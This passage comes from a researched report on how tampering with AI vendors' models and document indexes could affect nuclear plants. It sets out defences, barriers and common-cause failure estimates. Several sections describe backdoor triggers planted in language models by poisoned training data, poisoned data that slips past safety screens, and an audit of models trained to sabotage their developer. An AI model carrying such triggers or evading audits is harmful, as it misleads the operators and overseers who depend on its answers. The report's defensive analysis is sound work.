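A second part of the study is closer to what a nuclear vendor might do. Souly and colleagues took a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it further to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model trained only on clean examples. The researchers got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

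The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers don't know whether a subtler one, such as giving wrong advice about one type of valve, would need more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether the triggers would survive the safety training that developers normally give a model before release. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger. The largest model was small by current standards. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer. The study used models that write text, so it isn't direct evidence about search models such as Atomic Canyon's FERMI family.

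#### Checking the data and testing the model

Developers can screen training data for harmful content, but two recent experiments suggest that screening misses some of it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) found that an AI, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misbehave. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden trigger in small models once clean data is added, so checking each dataset separately may miss the danger.

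These are all experiments. There is no public report of anyone poisoning a nuclear vendor's model.

Testing the finished model can work better if the problem is not hidden. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The audit caught all three sabotage models and raised no false alarms. But the researchers had not trained those models to hide what they were doing, and five models is a small sample. A nuclear operator is also unlikely to have as much time or expertise for an audit as Anthropic does.

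### The documents a tool searches

Tampering is easier to detect in the documents an AI tool searches than in a model, because people can read the documents. If someone suspects that an intruder has changed a guidance document, they can compare it with the publisher's copy and see which words differ. Repairs are also simple, because the vendor can restore the original and rebuild the index without retraining a model.

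A publisher can also sign its documents. The signature shows that the text hasn't changed since the publisher signed it, but not that it is correct or current. Instead of writing false text, an intruder might be able to substitute an old, properly signed procedure for the current one.

The signature also no longer protects the text once the tool splits the document into passages and stores them in its index. An intruder could change a stored passage without altering the signed original. To guard against this, the vendor can keep a fingerprint of each passage and regularly rebuild a sample of the index from the originals. The tool can also show users the publisher's copy, instead of the stored one, when they click a citation.

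Sheh and Geappen distinguish between a data aggregator, which decides what belongs in a collection, and a data host, which stores the files and may not know they are part of one. A file can therefore change at the host after the aggregator has approved it. Nobody would notice the change if the aggregator had recorded only the file's location, but if it had also recorded a fingerprint of the file, the vendor's program could reject the changed version.

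Operators can test the documents an AI system searches by asking it questions whose answers they already know. This works well for a document that many questions draw on, but a collection of a million documents contains far more facts than anyone could ask about. An intruder who changed one number in one table would have a good chance of going unnoticed until somebody needed that number.

### Why ten acceptance tests are not ten independent tests

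Before an operator starts using a new tool or version, it normally runs an acceptance test. For an AI assistant, engineers might ask a few hundred questions and compare the answers with what they know. If ten plants test the same model with similar questions and all ten are satisfied, they have mostly repeated one test.

Suppose a tampered model gives a wrong answer to one in 1,000 questions that engineers might realistically ask. A plant that asks 200 questions has about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If all ten plants ask the same 200 questions, their combined chance is still about 18 percent. It may be slightly higher in practice, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. If each plant instead writes its own 200 questions and none overlap, the plants ask 2,000 different questions and have about an 86 percent chance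 of getting at least one wrong answer.

Plants could easily end up with similar questions without planning to. They might use the vendor's sample questions, copy a list from an industry working group, or ask the same chatbot to write some. Their engineers also have similar training and tend to worry about the same equipment.

Asking different questions may still not expose a hidden trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody would type by chance, neither 200 nor 2,000 ordinary questions will activate it. The calculation also assumes that engineers recognise wrong answers, which is less likely for the questions on which they most need help.

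Repeating the test at each plant has some value because it can show that the tool works on that plant's computers, finds that plant's records and follows its access rules. But staff at the tenth plant may shorten their test after hearing that nine others had no trouble.

### One wrong recommendation at several sites

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes how tampering could lead to a wrong decision. In its scenario, an electricity grid operator uses a vendor's assistant that searches manuals, past incidents and procedures. Someone tampers with one of those sources or with a model update, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action. A tired, rushed employee accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools may then reuse the wrong information.

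Thapa and colleagues' scenario is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that empirical evidence on how failures spread from one system to another is sparse. Only 23 of the sources dealt with the subject. But a similar scenario is easy to imagine in nuclear maintenance.

Suppose plants should inspect a certain type of pump bearing every 12 months, but someone changes the interval to 36 months in a guidance document that many plants search with an AI tool. The tool updates its index overnight. Over the following weeks, maintenance planners at four sites ask it how often to inspect the bearing.

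At the first site, an engineer compares the answer with the plant's own copy of the pump maker's manual. The manual lists 12 months, so the engineer calls the vendor. If the vendor takes the call seriously, it corrects the document for everyone.

At the second site, the reviewer is just as careful but checks the answer by opening the document the tool cites. The document lists 36 months, so the reviewer approves the change, and a second reviewer does the same. The plant's records now show two approvals, but both reviewers relied on the same altered page.

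The third site uses an AI agent that drafts changes to the maintenance schedule. The change for the bearing is one of 80 that a supervisor has to approve that afternoon, and the previous few hundred were fine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Thapa and colleagues think newer AI makes this problem worse, because its answers are persuasive and people use it for more tasks.

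The fourth site runs the tool on its own computers and refreshes its documents only every three months, so it still gets the right answer. After the next refresh it will get the wrong one, unless the first site's warning arrives before then.

Nothing breaks immediately at the second or third site. A plant often has several identical pumps so that one can take over if another fails, but the longer maintenance interval would apply to all of them. The wrong recommendation could therefore make both a pump and its backup more likely to fail. Staff could still notice the problem, because a worn bearing usually vibrates or heats up before it fails and they routinely test important pumps. The most likely outcome is probably an unplanned repair.

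The mistake could also spread because plants learn from each other's experience. If the second site reports that it has moved to 36 months without trouble, planners elsewhere may treat the report as independent evidence for the change. The report would remain uncorrected even if the original document were fixed.

Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer consults something that the tool's supplier can't alter, such as a paper manual or a colleague who knows the pump. Checking every answer this way would take so much time that the operator would lose most of the tool's benefit. Such checks make more sense for changes that affect several identical machines at once or stay in force for years.

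### Defences

#### Provenance records

Provenance records help a vendor trace a bad component to the plants that received it. After the Shai-Hulud attack, for instance, a company with an up-to-date list of its packages could check that list for infected versions instead of searching its computers.

Bills of materials are better developed for ordinary software than for AI. Sheh and Geappen report that two common formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for a model's training data and origins. Many developers also publish a "model card", but they say it mostly describes how the model performs and only sometimes what went into it. An operator can require a bill of materials in its contract.

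An intruder who controls the build system may be able to write false provenance records, so a separate machine with separate logins should sign them. Thapa and colleagues note that signatures and provenance records can show where a component came from and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether it will behave safely. They recommend combining these checks with behaviour tests, monitoring and a way to return to an earlier version.

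#### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code gets exactly the same program. Two teams can then build the program on separate computers and compare the results. Such a comparison would very likely have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds, because the doctored file existed only on the company's build system. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

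Comparing the two builds can't reveal harmful code in the source, since both teams would build the same harmful program. The comparison also fails if intruders have got into both build systems, so the two should not share administrators.

Models are much harder to reproduce. Training involves random choices, and small differences between chips can change the result, so two untampered runs usually produce different models. Retraining a large model would also be far too expensive. A vendor can more realistically keep fingerprints of the training data and of the model at several points during training. Investigators could use these to find out when something changed, although the fingerprints wouldn't prove that the data was clean.

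#### Staged release

In a staged release, a vendor sends a new version to a few customers first and waits before sending it to the rest. Suppose two of twelve plants get the new version four weeks early, and a typical plant encounters a certain fault once every 50 days on average. The chance that at least one of the two plants encounters the fault in that time is about two in three. If staff there recognise and report it, the other ten plants never install that version.

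It is hard to decide how long to wait before using new software. Security companies and programmers noticed Shai-Hulud quickly, so a vendor that waited a week before using any new package would have avoided many of the infected ones. Some package tools now let programmers set such a delay. But the SolarWinds tampering was discovered nine months after the first tampered update, and no vendor would hold back an update for that long. An attacker who knows about the delay can also write code that does nothing until it ends.

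Delaying updates is also risky, because many of them repair flaws that attackers already know about. A vendor could release urgent repairs quickly and hold back new models or features, which are rarely urgent. The vendor would then have to package repairs separately, and the operator would have to trust the "urgent" label, which an intruder in the vendor's systems might also put on a tampered update.

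Hosted tools need particular care because the vendor can change them for every customer at once. During the first stage of a rollout, the vendor could run the old and new models side by side on the same questions and have a person review the answers that differ. The first plants to get the new model should preferably be ones that use the tool for low-stakes work. They also need a quick way to return to the old version, so the vendor has to keep it working.

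#### Independent test sets

Plants can make their acceptance tests more independent by writing questions from their own records. An engineer might pick a repair from ten years ago and write down what went wrong and what fixed it before asking the tool. The plant should keep some of these questions secret from the vendor, because a vendor that knows them may tune its product to them, even with good intentions. An intruder in the vendor's systems could also learn from them which answers not to tamper with. Questions put to a hosted tool pass through the vendor's systems and are no longer secret, so a plant needs new ones for each major version.

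Writing good questions takes time from experienced engineers, who are usually busy. Plants could reduce the work by dividing up the topics, with one writing questions about pumps and another about electrical equipment. They could tell each other about failures without sharing their full lists of questions. An operator with a dozen plants could organise this itself, but an operator with only one would need partners, and would gain the most from working with a plant whose staff had learned the job elsewhere.

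## What separates an AI vendor from reactor controls

Even if a tampered AI tool gives a wrong answer that no test catches, that answer is still several steps from affecting a reactor. Operators run most of their AI products on the business network, and several barriers separate that network from the plant control systems. US security rules, which the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would revise, legally require operators to maintain these barriers. The barriers protect well against an intruder who sends commands over a network, but much less against one who misleads a person.

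### Security levels and zones

The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) recommends sorting a plant's systems by the worst that could happen if someone compromised them. Its example plant has five security levels, with level 1 the strictest.

| Level | Example systems | Network data allowed in | Remote maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor protection | None | No |
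| 2 | Operational control | Acknowledgements and a few controlled signals | No |
| 3 | Process supervision in the control room | Limited traffic from level 4; no internet | Case by case |
| 4 | Work orders, work permits, technical documents | Authorised traffic from trusted networks; no internet | Yes, with controls |
| 5 | Office software | Internet, with protective measures | Yes, for authorised users |

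The operator groups the systems at each level into zones and guards the boundaries between them. Two shutdown systems at level 1 can be in separate zones, so that an intruder in one isn't automatically in the other. The IAEA also advises against any direct path through several zones, so an intruder who starts in the office email would have to cross each boundary in turn, and staff would have a chance to notice at each one.

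Levels and zones help keep a break-in on the business network from affecting plant equipment. They do less to prevent the break-in itself, because office computers need the internet. Levels and zones also can't stop staff from believing a wrong answer from the AI.

Hosted AI tools fit awkwardly into this scheme. Levels 4 and 5 roughly make up the business network, but the IAEA's example allows internet access only at level 5 and puts work orders and technical documents, the records that make an AI assistant most useful, at level 4. An operator that followed the example strictly would have to run the assistant on site, as Diablo Canyon does, or copy the records down to level 5. The example isn't binding, and some operators probably treat maintenance records as ordinary office data.

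### One-way data links

A firewall filters traffic using rules that people sometimes get wrong. A data diode is a more reliable barrier because its hardware can carry data in only one direction. Typically, the plant side has only a light transmitter and the office side has only a receiver. Engineers can watch a pump's temperature from their desks, but their computers can't send commands back to the pump.

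In the IAEA's example, data can leave level 1 but not enter it. The agency strongly discourages exceptions, and some countries ban them. Level 2 is slightly less strict, because it accepts messages confirming that data has arrived.

One-way links are the best protection against an AI vendor's software directly affecting plant equipment, but they don't prevent the other three degrees of exposure. Plant data flows out through the link, so a vendor that receives it can leak it. The vendor's software can also misread the data and give staff bad advice. To protect secrets, the IAEA reverses the direction, so that information can enter a restricted network but not leave it, which means a single one-way link can't protect both equipment and secrets.

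### Are plants isolated from the internet?

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) describes the critical systems at the 55 operating US plants as "isolated from external networks, including the internet", a separation often called an air gap. This description is plausible for reactor protection systems, but it doesn't cover the whole plant. Isolated systems can also still receive files. The IAEA notes that isolated zones with digital equipment always depend on something from outside, such as updates on a USB stick or disc. The NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10, Cybersecurity* (2026) lists portable media, the supply chain, and wired and wireless connections among the possible attack pathways.

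In 2015, Chatham House called it a myth that all nuclear facilities are air-gapped, because some had outside connections that their operators didn't always know about. More recently, it added that air gaps are often impossible for small reactors that need remote access.

The best-known example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which the Slammer computer worm infected in January 2003. Chatham House traces the infection to an IT consultant's device. According to accounts from the time, the worm spread from a contractor's network over a connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. It then moved from the business network to the plant network, where its traffic disabled a safety display for almost five hours and another monitoring computer for about six. The reactor had already been shut down for nearly a year for other reasons, and the older analogue instruments kept working.

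Nobody aimed Slammer at Davis-Besse. The infection also happened six years before the NRC issued its current cybersecurity rule, so it isn't strong evidence about US plants today. But the worm got in through a connection set up for a trusted contractor, and an AI vendor's remote support account is a similar connection.

Some newer evidence suggests that barriers need constant attention. The Inspector General reports that NRC inspectors have found hundreds of cybersecurity deficiencies since 2022. They inspected every plant twice in that time, so they found about two or more deficiencies per inspection on average. The audit doesn't list the deficiencies, and many may have been minor.

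### Portable media and maintenance computers

Someone has to carry files into an isolated system when its software needs repair. In the IAEA's example, staff may not connect their own devices, and each maintenance computer belongs to only one security level. At level 1, someone must approve and check every storage device, and a two-person rule prevents anyone from making changes alone. Plants can also scan files at a dedicated station before bringing them in, and NRC inspectors may choose to examine those stations.

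These controls make it harder for ordinary malware on a contractor's laptop to reach plant equipment. They are weaker against a tampered update from a genuine supplier, because scanners mostly look for malware they can recognise and the update may carry the supplier's valid signature, as it did in the SolarWinds attack.

A scanner also can't detect bad advice. Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant what temperature should set off an alarm, gets a wrong answer, and types it into a maintenance computer. The resulting file contains a wrong number but no malware. This barrier therefore doesn't stop an AI assistant from influencing staff decisions, and a wrong decision can still affect equipment.

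### Protection systems of different design

A reactor protection system automatically shuts the reactor down when a measurement, such as pressure or temperature, crosses a limit. It usually has several identical channels in case one breaks. But if they run the same software, one hidden error could cause a common-cause failure within a single plant by disabling all of them.

Designers can reduce this risk by adding a second system that works differently, such as one that uses wired relays instead of software. The IAEA cites a plant with two independent shutdown systems of different design. To disable both, an attacker would need to know two technologies and probably go through two suppliers.

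This barrier mainly keeps an effect on plant equipment from causing a release of radiation. It doesn't protect information or the business network, and it can't prevent some effects on equipment, such as an unnecessary shutdown after a false reading. Different designs also don't help much against maintenance mistakes. If one AI tool drafts the test procedures for both systems, the same error could appear in both.

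### People who approve actions

Staff who review an AI tool's advice are the main barrier against bad decisions, but an intruder can fool them without breaching any technical barrier. Trent Nelson, a computer security officer at the IAEA, gave an example in the agency's 2023 bulletin in which attackers compromise a supplier and falsify a work order, and a trusted technician with authorised access then does something subtly wrong.

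Suppose the work order gives the wrong setting for a valve. The technician is allowed into the room and has the right tools. No command crosses a one-way link, and there is no USB stick to scan. A second technician who checks the valve against the same work order will confirm the wrong setting.

A test after the work is more likely to reveal the mistake, because the result depends on how the valve behaves. But the valve may still pass if the test's acceptance limits come from the same altered document. Plants also tend to work on redundant pumps or valves one at a time, which gives staff longer to notice the mistake before repeating it on the others.

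An AI vendor whose tool helps to write procedures could affect a plant in this way without any connection to its controls.

Malware could mislead control room operators too. The IAEA warns that it could falsify sensor readings, and that operators would at first respond to what their screens displayed. A research project with members from 13 countries studied such attacks on the University of São Paulo's simulator of a fictitious plant called Asherah. Researchers used data from the simulator to train software that looks for small inconsistencies. This software could warn operators that their screens are wrong, but attackers could compromise its supplier too.

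### What would bring AI closer to the controls

Document assistants such as NIVA are a long way from reactor control because they only give text to a person. For that text to affect equipment, someone has to believe it, put it into a procedure or work order, get it past reviewers and carry it out. For it to cause a radiation release, the plant's protection systems would normally have to fail as well. Newer uses of AI would remove some of these steps.

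#### Troubleshooting and online monitoring

Troubleshooting assistants don't change the technical barriers, but staff will have less time to check the assistants' answers. There seems to be no public report yet of how Atomic Canyon's promised pilot has gone.

Online monitoring software continuously checks plant measurements for early signs of a fault. Many plants already use some form of it, and a one-way link can supply the data without giving the software any control. The danger is that staff will inspect equipment less often because they trust the software, although reducing inspections is also much of the reason for buying it.

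#### Remotely operated small reactors

Remote operation is a bigger change because it requires sending commands into the plant. In 2023 the IAEA counted more than 80 designs for small modular reactors. Such a reactor typically produces up to 300 megawatts, about a third of a traditional reactor's output. Some designers plan to have few staff on site, and Chatham House notes that some reactors are meant to run with none. One control room might also supervise several reactors, so a compromise there could affect all of them.

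No commercial power reactor appears to be under remote AI control today. But Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a small-scale version, announced in July 2026, in which computers in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, with the help of Microsoft's cloud in Virginia. The researchers first used an automatic control loop. They then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards, and ran it in a simulation of the reactor's physics. The system calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions to the reactor, without anyone on site moving the rod by hand.

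The experiment gave a distant computer a path to reactor equipment that a strict one-way link would have blocked. PUR1's own safety systems could override remote commands throughout. The reactor produces only about 10 kilowatts of heat, compared with roughly three million kilowatts at a large power plant, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that remote control is possible than that it would be safe at a power plant.

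#### Idaho's work with NVIDIA

The laboratory also leads Prometheus, a project that uses AI to speed up reactor design, construction and operation. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* (2026) reports that the laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress in January that Prometheus would demonstrate a reactor "operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention".

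The plans have seemed more modest since then. When Idaho National Laboratory (2026) announced its partnership with NVIDIA in February, it promised to keep humans involved. The partners planned to evaluate NVIDIA systems on site for real-time operations and to use data from the laboratory's reactors to check digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real equipment. One of those reactors, MARVEL, was not yet running. POWER reported that MARVEL was expected to connect to a small local grid in late 2027 or early 2028.

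Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* page now describes "autonomous operations" as AI that monitors a plant, detects anomalies and recommends actions under human oversight. This is closer to online monitoring than to a reactor that runs itself. The laboratory may still intend to build the reactor Wagner described, but it has not announced that AI is operating one.

World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) reports that the US government selected Prometheus in July for $60 million over three years, subject to negotiation. Larson's *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (2026) reports that Microsoft has separately committed $60 million to the wider federal programme, the Genesis Mission, and that the company's work with the national laboratories includes automating reactor control.

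The laboratory aims to deploy the first production version of the Prometheus platform by March 2027. Its partners include NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Westinghouse and Atomic Canyon, as well as competing reactor developers such as Oklo, TerraPower and X-energy. If those developers all rely on the platform, very different reactors could share a supplier from the start. The developers will be able to run their own copies, but a bad update could still reach all of them.

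#### Safer designs

New reactors can also have protections that older plants lack. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) describes a three-step analysis that starts with the reactor's design. Designers first try to eliminate or reduce the harm that an attack could cause, for example with cooling that works without pumps or computers. They then try to keep attackers away from the systems where dangers remain, and add active security controls last. The NRC proposed similar guidance in June 2026, in *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

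If the first step succeeds, a false command might stop the reactor but could not release much radiation. This is probably the best argument for allowing some remote control. A fleet of such reactors could still stop producing power all at once if its shared control software failed.

### How much assurance the barriers give

Chatham House sees only a small possibility that a cyberattack on a nuclear plant would cause a meltdown or a significant release of radiation, because plants have backups for functions such as cooling. The chance should be even smaller if the attack starts at the vendor of a document assistant, because the intruder would be much further from the reactor controls.

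No publicly known cyberattack has caused a release of radiation from a reactor. In 2014, hackers stole reactor blueprints and employees' details from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, but the South Korean government said they had not reached any control systems. But there are few public cases to learn from, and Chatham House points out that operators and governments often keep incidents secret.

The NRC's Inspector General also offers some support, calling the agency's inspection programme "fundamentally robust". But the auditors assessed the programme's guidance, staff and resources, and did not test whether a skilled attacker could get into a plant. Eight of the 24 qualified inspectors had less than a year's experience, and in 2026 the NRC began inspecting each plant every three years instead of every two. Operators can now volunteer to demonstrate their defences in a realistic test, which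 would provide better evidence, but the public cannot see the results.

Benjamin and Hoff (2025), who work for the industrial security company Dragos, wrote *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom's Civil Nuclear Sector* at the request of the UK's nuclear regulator. They argue that air gaps are becoming harder to maintain and that control systems in different industries increasingly use the same parts. Attackers can therefore reuse what they learn at one site at another. They also expect dependence on outside AI models to make supply chains more attractive targets.

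The best evidence for the argument about common designs is the development of malware for industrial equipment. Stuxnet was built for one site, whereas FrostyGoop, which the security company Dragos dates to 2024, can be adapted to new targets by changing a settings file. The argument's proponents don't cite a case in which such malware affected several nuclear plants, and Dragos sells protection against it, but the argument is still reasonable.

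The Inspector General found that 54 of the 55 US plants had based their security plans on the same industry template. A gap in the template could therefore appear at many plants, although each plant adapts the template to its own site. Sharing a template also makes good practice easier to spread.

Both views can be right. Today's document assistants are very unlikely to cause a release of radiation, but that is weak evidence that a future fleet of identical reactors that accept commands from a shared cloud service would be safe. It is also weak evidence that lesser harms, such as unplanned shutdowns, are unlikely.

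The strength of several barriers depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks on a work order each miss a wrong valve setting one time in ten. If the checks are independent, the mistake gets past all three only one time in 1,000. If all three rely on the same altered document, the mistake could get past them nearly one time in ten. If one of the three used a separate source, such as the valve maker's own manual, that rate would fall to about one in 100.

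## Estimating how many facilities could be affected at once

Nuclear engineers have spent decades estimating how often supposedly independent equipment fails together. Suppose each of a plant's two cooling pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the pumps were independent, both would fail together once in a million attempts. But the same technician may have fitted the wrong seal to both, so analysts add a separate term for failures with a shared cause.

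### The beta factor

The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with similar components. Suppose two identical pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If β is 0.05, one in 20 of those failures comes from a cause that disables both pumps. Both then fail together about once in 20,000 attempts (0.05 × 1/1,000), 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. A third identical pump hardly helps, because in this simple model the shared cause disables it too.

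That is often too pessimistic for larger groups, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed version called alpha factors. These are the shares of failure events that disable exactly one component in a group, exactly two, and so on. For a group of four emergency diesel generators, the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* lists 98.7 percent for one generator, 0.7 percent for two, 0.5 percent for three and 0.15 percent for all four.

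Those figures come from components within a single reactor unit. Some analysts had also applied them to neighbouring units on the same site, and NRC staff suspected that this exaggerated the risk. The staff reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found that only 10 involved more than one unit. Six of the 10 involved strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water. That makes sense because neighbouring units often draw their water from the same place. For now, the NRC multiplies the shared-cause figures by 0.1 for most components in different units. In its example, this cuts the chance that all four generators fail from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 220,000.

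Applying the same discount to an AI vendor would be a mistake. The NRC staff compared units on the same site, whereas a vendor's customers may be on different continents. The staff also acknowledge that they couldn't identify cases in which a single component failed at each unit for the same reason. A tampered AI tool could easily cause that pattern by producing one wrong setting at each of many plants, none of which would look like a common-cause failure on its own.

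### How well the beta factor fits an AI supplier

The beta factor works reasonably well for accidents at a supplier, such as a faulty update or an outage at a cloud host, and operators could measure it. For example, if a tool went down 50 times in a year at a typical plant, and 10 of those outages also affected the other plants, β for outages would be 0.2.

The beta-factor model works badly for deliberate compromises because attackers, unlike corrosion, choose their targets. An intruder may well look for the vendor with the most customers. They can also wait until several plants are busy with outages, or try a method that worked on one vendor against the next. Calculating β from past failures means assuming that the causes will stay roughly the same.

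There is also no history to calculate it from. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the cause categories in the NRC's failure database as component, design, environment, human and other. The human category covers accidents, poor maintenance and bad procedures, and no category is specifically for sabotage. Even ordinary common-cause failures are becoming too rare to estimate easily. US plants had 164 of them from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020.

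Ma and colleagues suggest a better approach than relying on a general factor. If the failure of one digital control system would affect many components, they recommend including that dependence explicitly in the plant's risk model. The same approach suits an AI vendor. The analyst treats a compromise of the vendor as one event, then estimates how likely each plant's barriers are to fail if that happens.

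### Twenty plants with one vendor or twenty

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for a real vendor. There are 20 plants. Each vendor has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, and if that happens, each of its customers' barriers has a 10 percent chance of failing.

First suppose each plant has its own vendor. A plant's yearly chance of exposure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the expected number of exposed plants is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year. The chance that no plant is exposed is 0.999²⁰, or about 98.0 percent, so the chance that at least one is exposed is about 2.0 percent.

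The chance that three or more of the 20 plants are exposed in the same year by coincidence is about 1 in 890,000. There are 1,140 ways to pick three plants out of 20, and the chance that any particular three are all exposed is 0.001³, or one in a billion. Multiplying these by the chance that the other 17 are not exposed gives about 1.12 in a million for exactly three exposures. Including four or more exposures adds very little.

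If all 20 plants use one vendor, a compromise occurs in one year out of 100 on average. Each plant then has a 10 percent chance of exposure, so a compromise exposes two plants on average, and the expected number is again 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 a year. The chance that a compromise exposes none of the 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2 percent. The yearly chance of at least one exposure is therefore 0.01 × 87.8 percent, or 0.88 percent, which is less than half the figure for separate vendors.

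However, a shared vendor makes large events far more likely. If it is compromised, there is a 12.2 percent chance that no plant is exposed, 27.0 percent that one is, 28.5 percent that two are and 32.3 percent that three or more are. With a 0.01 annual probability of compromise, the chance of exposing three or more plants is about 1 in 310 a year, nearly 2,900 times the chance with separate vendors.

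The harm probably grows faster than the number of plants exposed at once, which would make sharing a vendor worse on average than using separate ones. Three plants that need help in the same week compete for the same few incident investigators, and a regulator may respond to several cases by restricting plants that were never exposed. If three exposed plants were exactly three times as bad as one, the two arrangements would be equally bad on average, and sharing would have the advantage of more years without trouble.

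A large vendor may have better security, but the shared vendor's yearly chance of compromise would have to be about 1 in 290,000 to bring the chance of three or more exposures back down to 1 in 890,000, which no company could demonstrate. Attackers may also find a vendor with 20 nuclear customers more attractive. If this raised its chance of compromise from 1 to 3 percent, the expected number of exposed plants would triple and sharing would be worse on every measure here.

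The advantage of separate vendors can also shrink if they share a lower-tier supplier. Suppose all 20 vendors rent computers from one cloud host, which has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a compromise that reaches every vendor. That risk alone creates about a 1 in 3,100 chance that three or more plants are exposed, far higher than the 1 in 890,000. This is one reason to calculate the effective number of suppliers at each tier as well as counting vendors.

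The 10 percent figure for the barriers also depends on the kind of exposure. It is probably much too high for an effect on plant equipment. It may be much too low for documents the vendor already stores, because a plant's own barriers can't protect files that have left the plant. If every compromise exposed every customer's files, the chance of three or more exposures would be about 1 in 1,000 with separate vendors and 1 in 100 with a shared one. Sharing a vendor would then raise the chance by a factor of ten instead of thousands.

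### When the barriers fail together

The example assumes that each plant's barriers fail independently, but they may not, because nearly all US plants based their security plans on the same template and staff at different plants may rely on the same altered document. The beta factor is useful here because it can describe the barriers instead of the vendor.

Suppose one barrier failure in ten comes from a cause that all 20 plants share, so β is 0.1. Each plant's overall chance of failure stays at 10 percent. After a compromise, there is a 1 percent chance that the shared cause makes every plant's barriers fail at once. Otherwise they fail independently, slightly less often than they would if there were no shared cause. If β is 1, every failure comes from the shared cause, so the barriers at all 20 plants hold or fail together.

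| Arrangement | Expected plants exposed a year | At least one | Three or more | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate vendors, independent barriers | 0.02 | 2.0% | 1 in 890,000 | Practically zero |
| One vendor, independent barriers | 0.02 | 0.88% | 1 in 310 | 1 in 14 million |
| One vendor, barriers with β = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.85% | 1 in 360 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One vendor, barriers with β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

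The expected number is the same in every row, so reporting only that number would hide the risk of many plants being exposed at once. Even a modest β makes a very large event about 1,400 times as likely. In that row, the 1-in-10,000 chance of ten or more exposures comes almost entirely from the chance that all 20 plants are exposed.

The chance of three or more exposures falls as the barriers become more alike, because it is more likely that all of them hold. A group of operators therefore needs to decide which size of event worries it most before it can say whether similar barriers are a problem.

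#### Whether a second AI model is an independent check

Facilities could check the vendor's answers with a model from another developer, but this helps less if the two models often make the same mistakes. If the second model is wrong on 5 percent of questions and its errors are independent of the first model's, it will miss at most about 5 percent of the first model's mistakes, but if it tends to fail on the same questions, it could miss half.

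There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public set of test results, 71 on another and 20 on a task that involved rating résumés. Models often chose the same wrong answer, especially when they had the same developer, a similar size or the same architecture. When two related Llama models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, which makes it harder for an operator to find two good models that make different errors.

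On a multiple-choice test with four options, two models that both guessed wrongly at random would agree a third of the time. The format can also create patterns that have nothing to do with knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examines which questions 24 models tended to get wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Once Ali corrected for this, only a marginal pattern remained, linked partly to two pairs of nearly identical models. Ali's test doesn't measure how often two models agree on a wrong answer, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it is a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice evidence.

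*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts, rather than multiple-choice answers, from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because an event that surprises everybody produces similar errors even in forecasters who reason independently. The answers to some questions may also have been in the models' training data.

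None of these tests used nuclear maintenance questions, and they measured ordinary mistakes rather than tampering. A second model should be better at catching tampering, because if an intruder has altered only the first vendor's model, there is no particular reason to expect another developer's model to repeat the planted error. This doesn't help if both tools search the same altered document, so the second model needs its own copy of the sources.

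### Spread from one vendor to another

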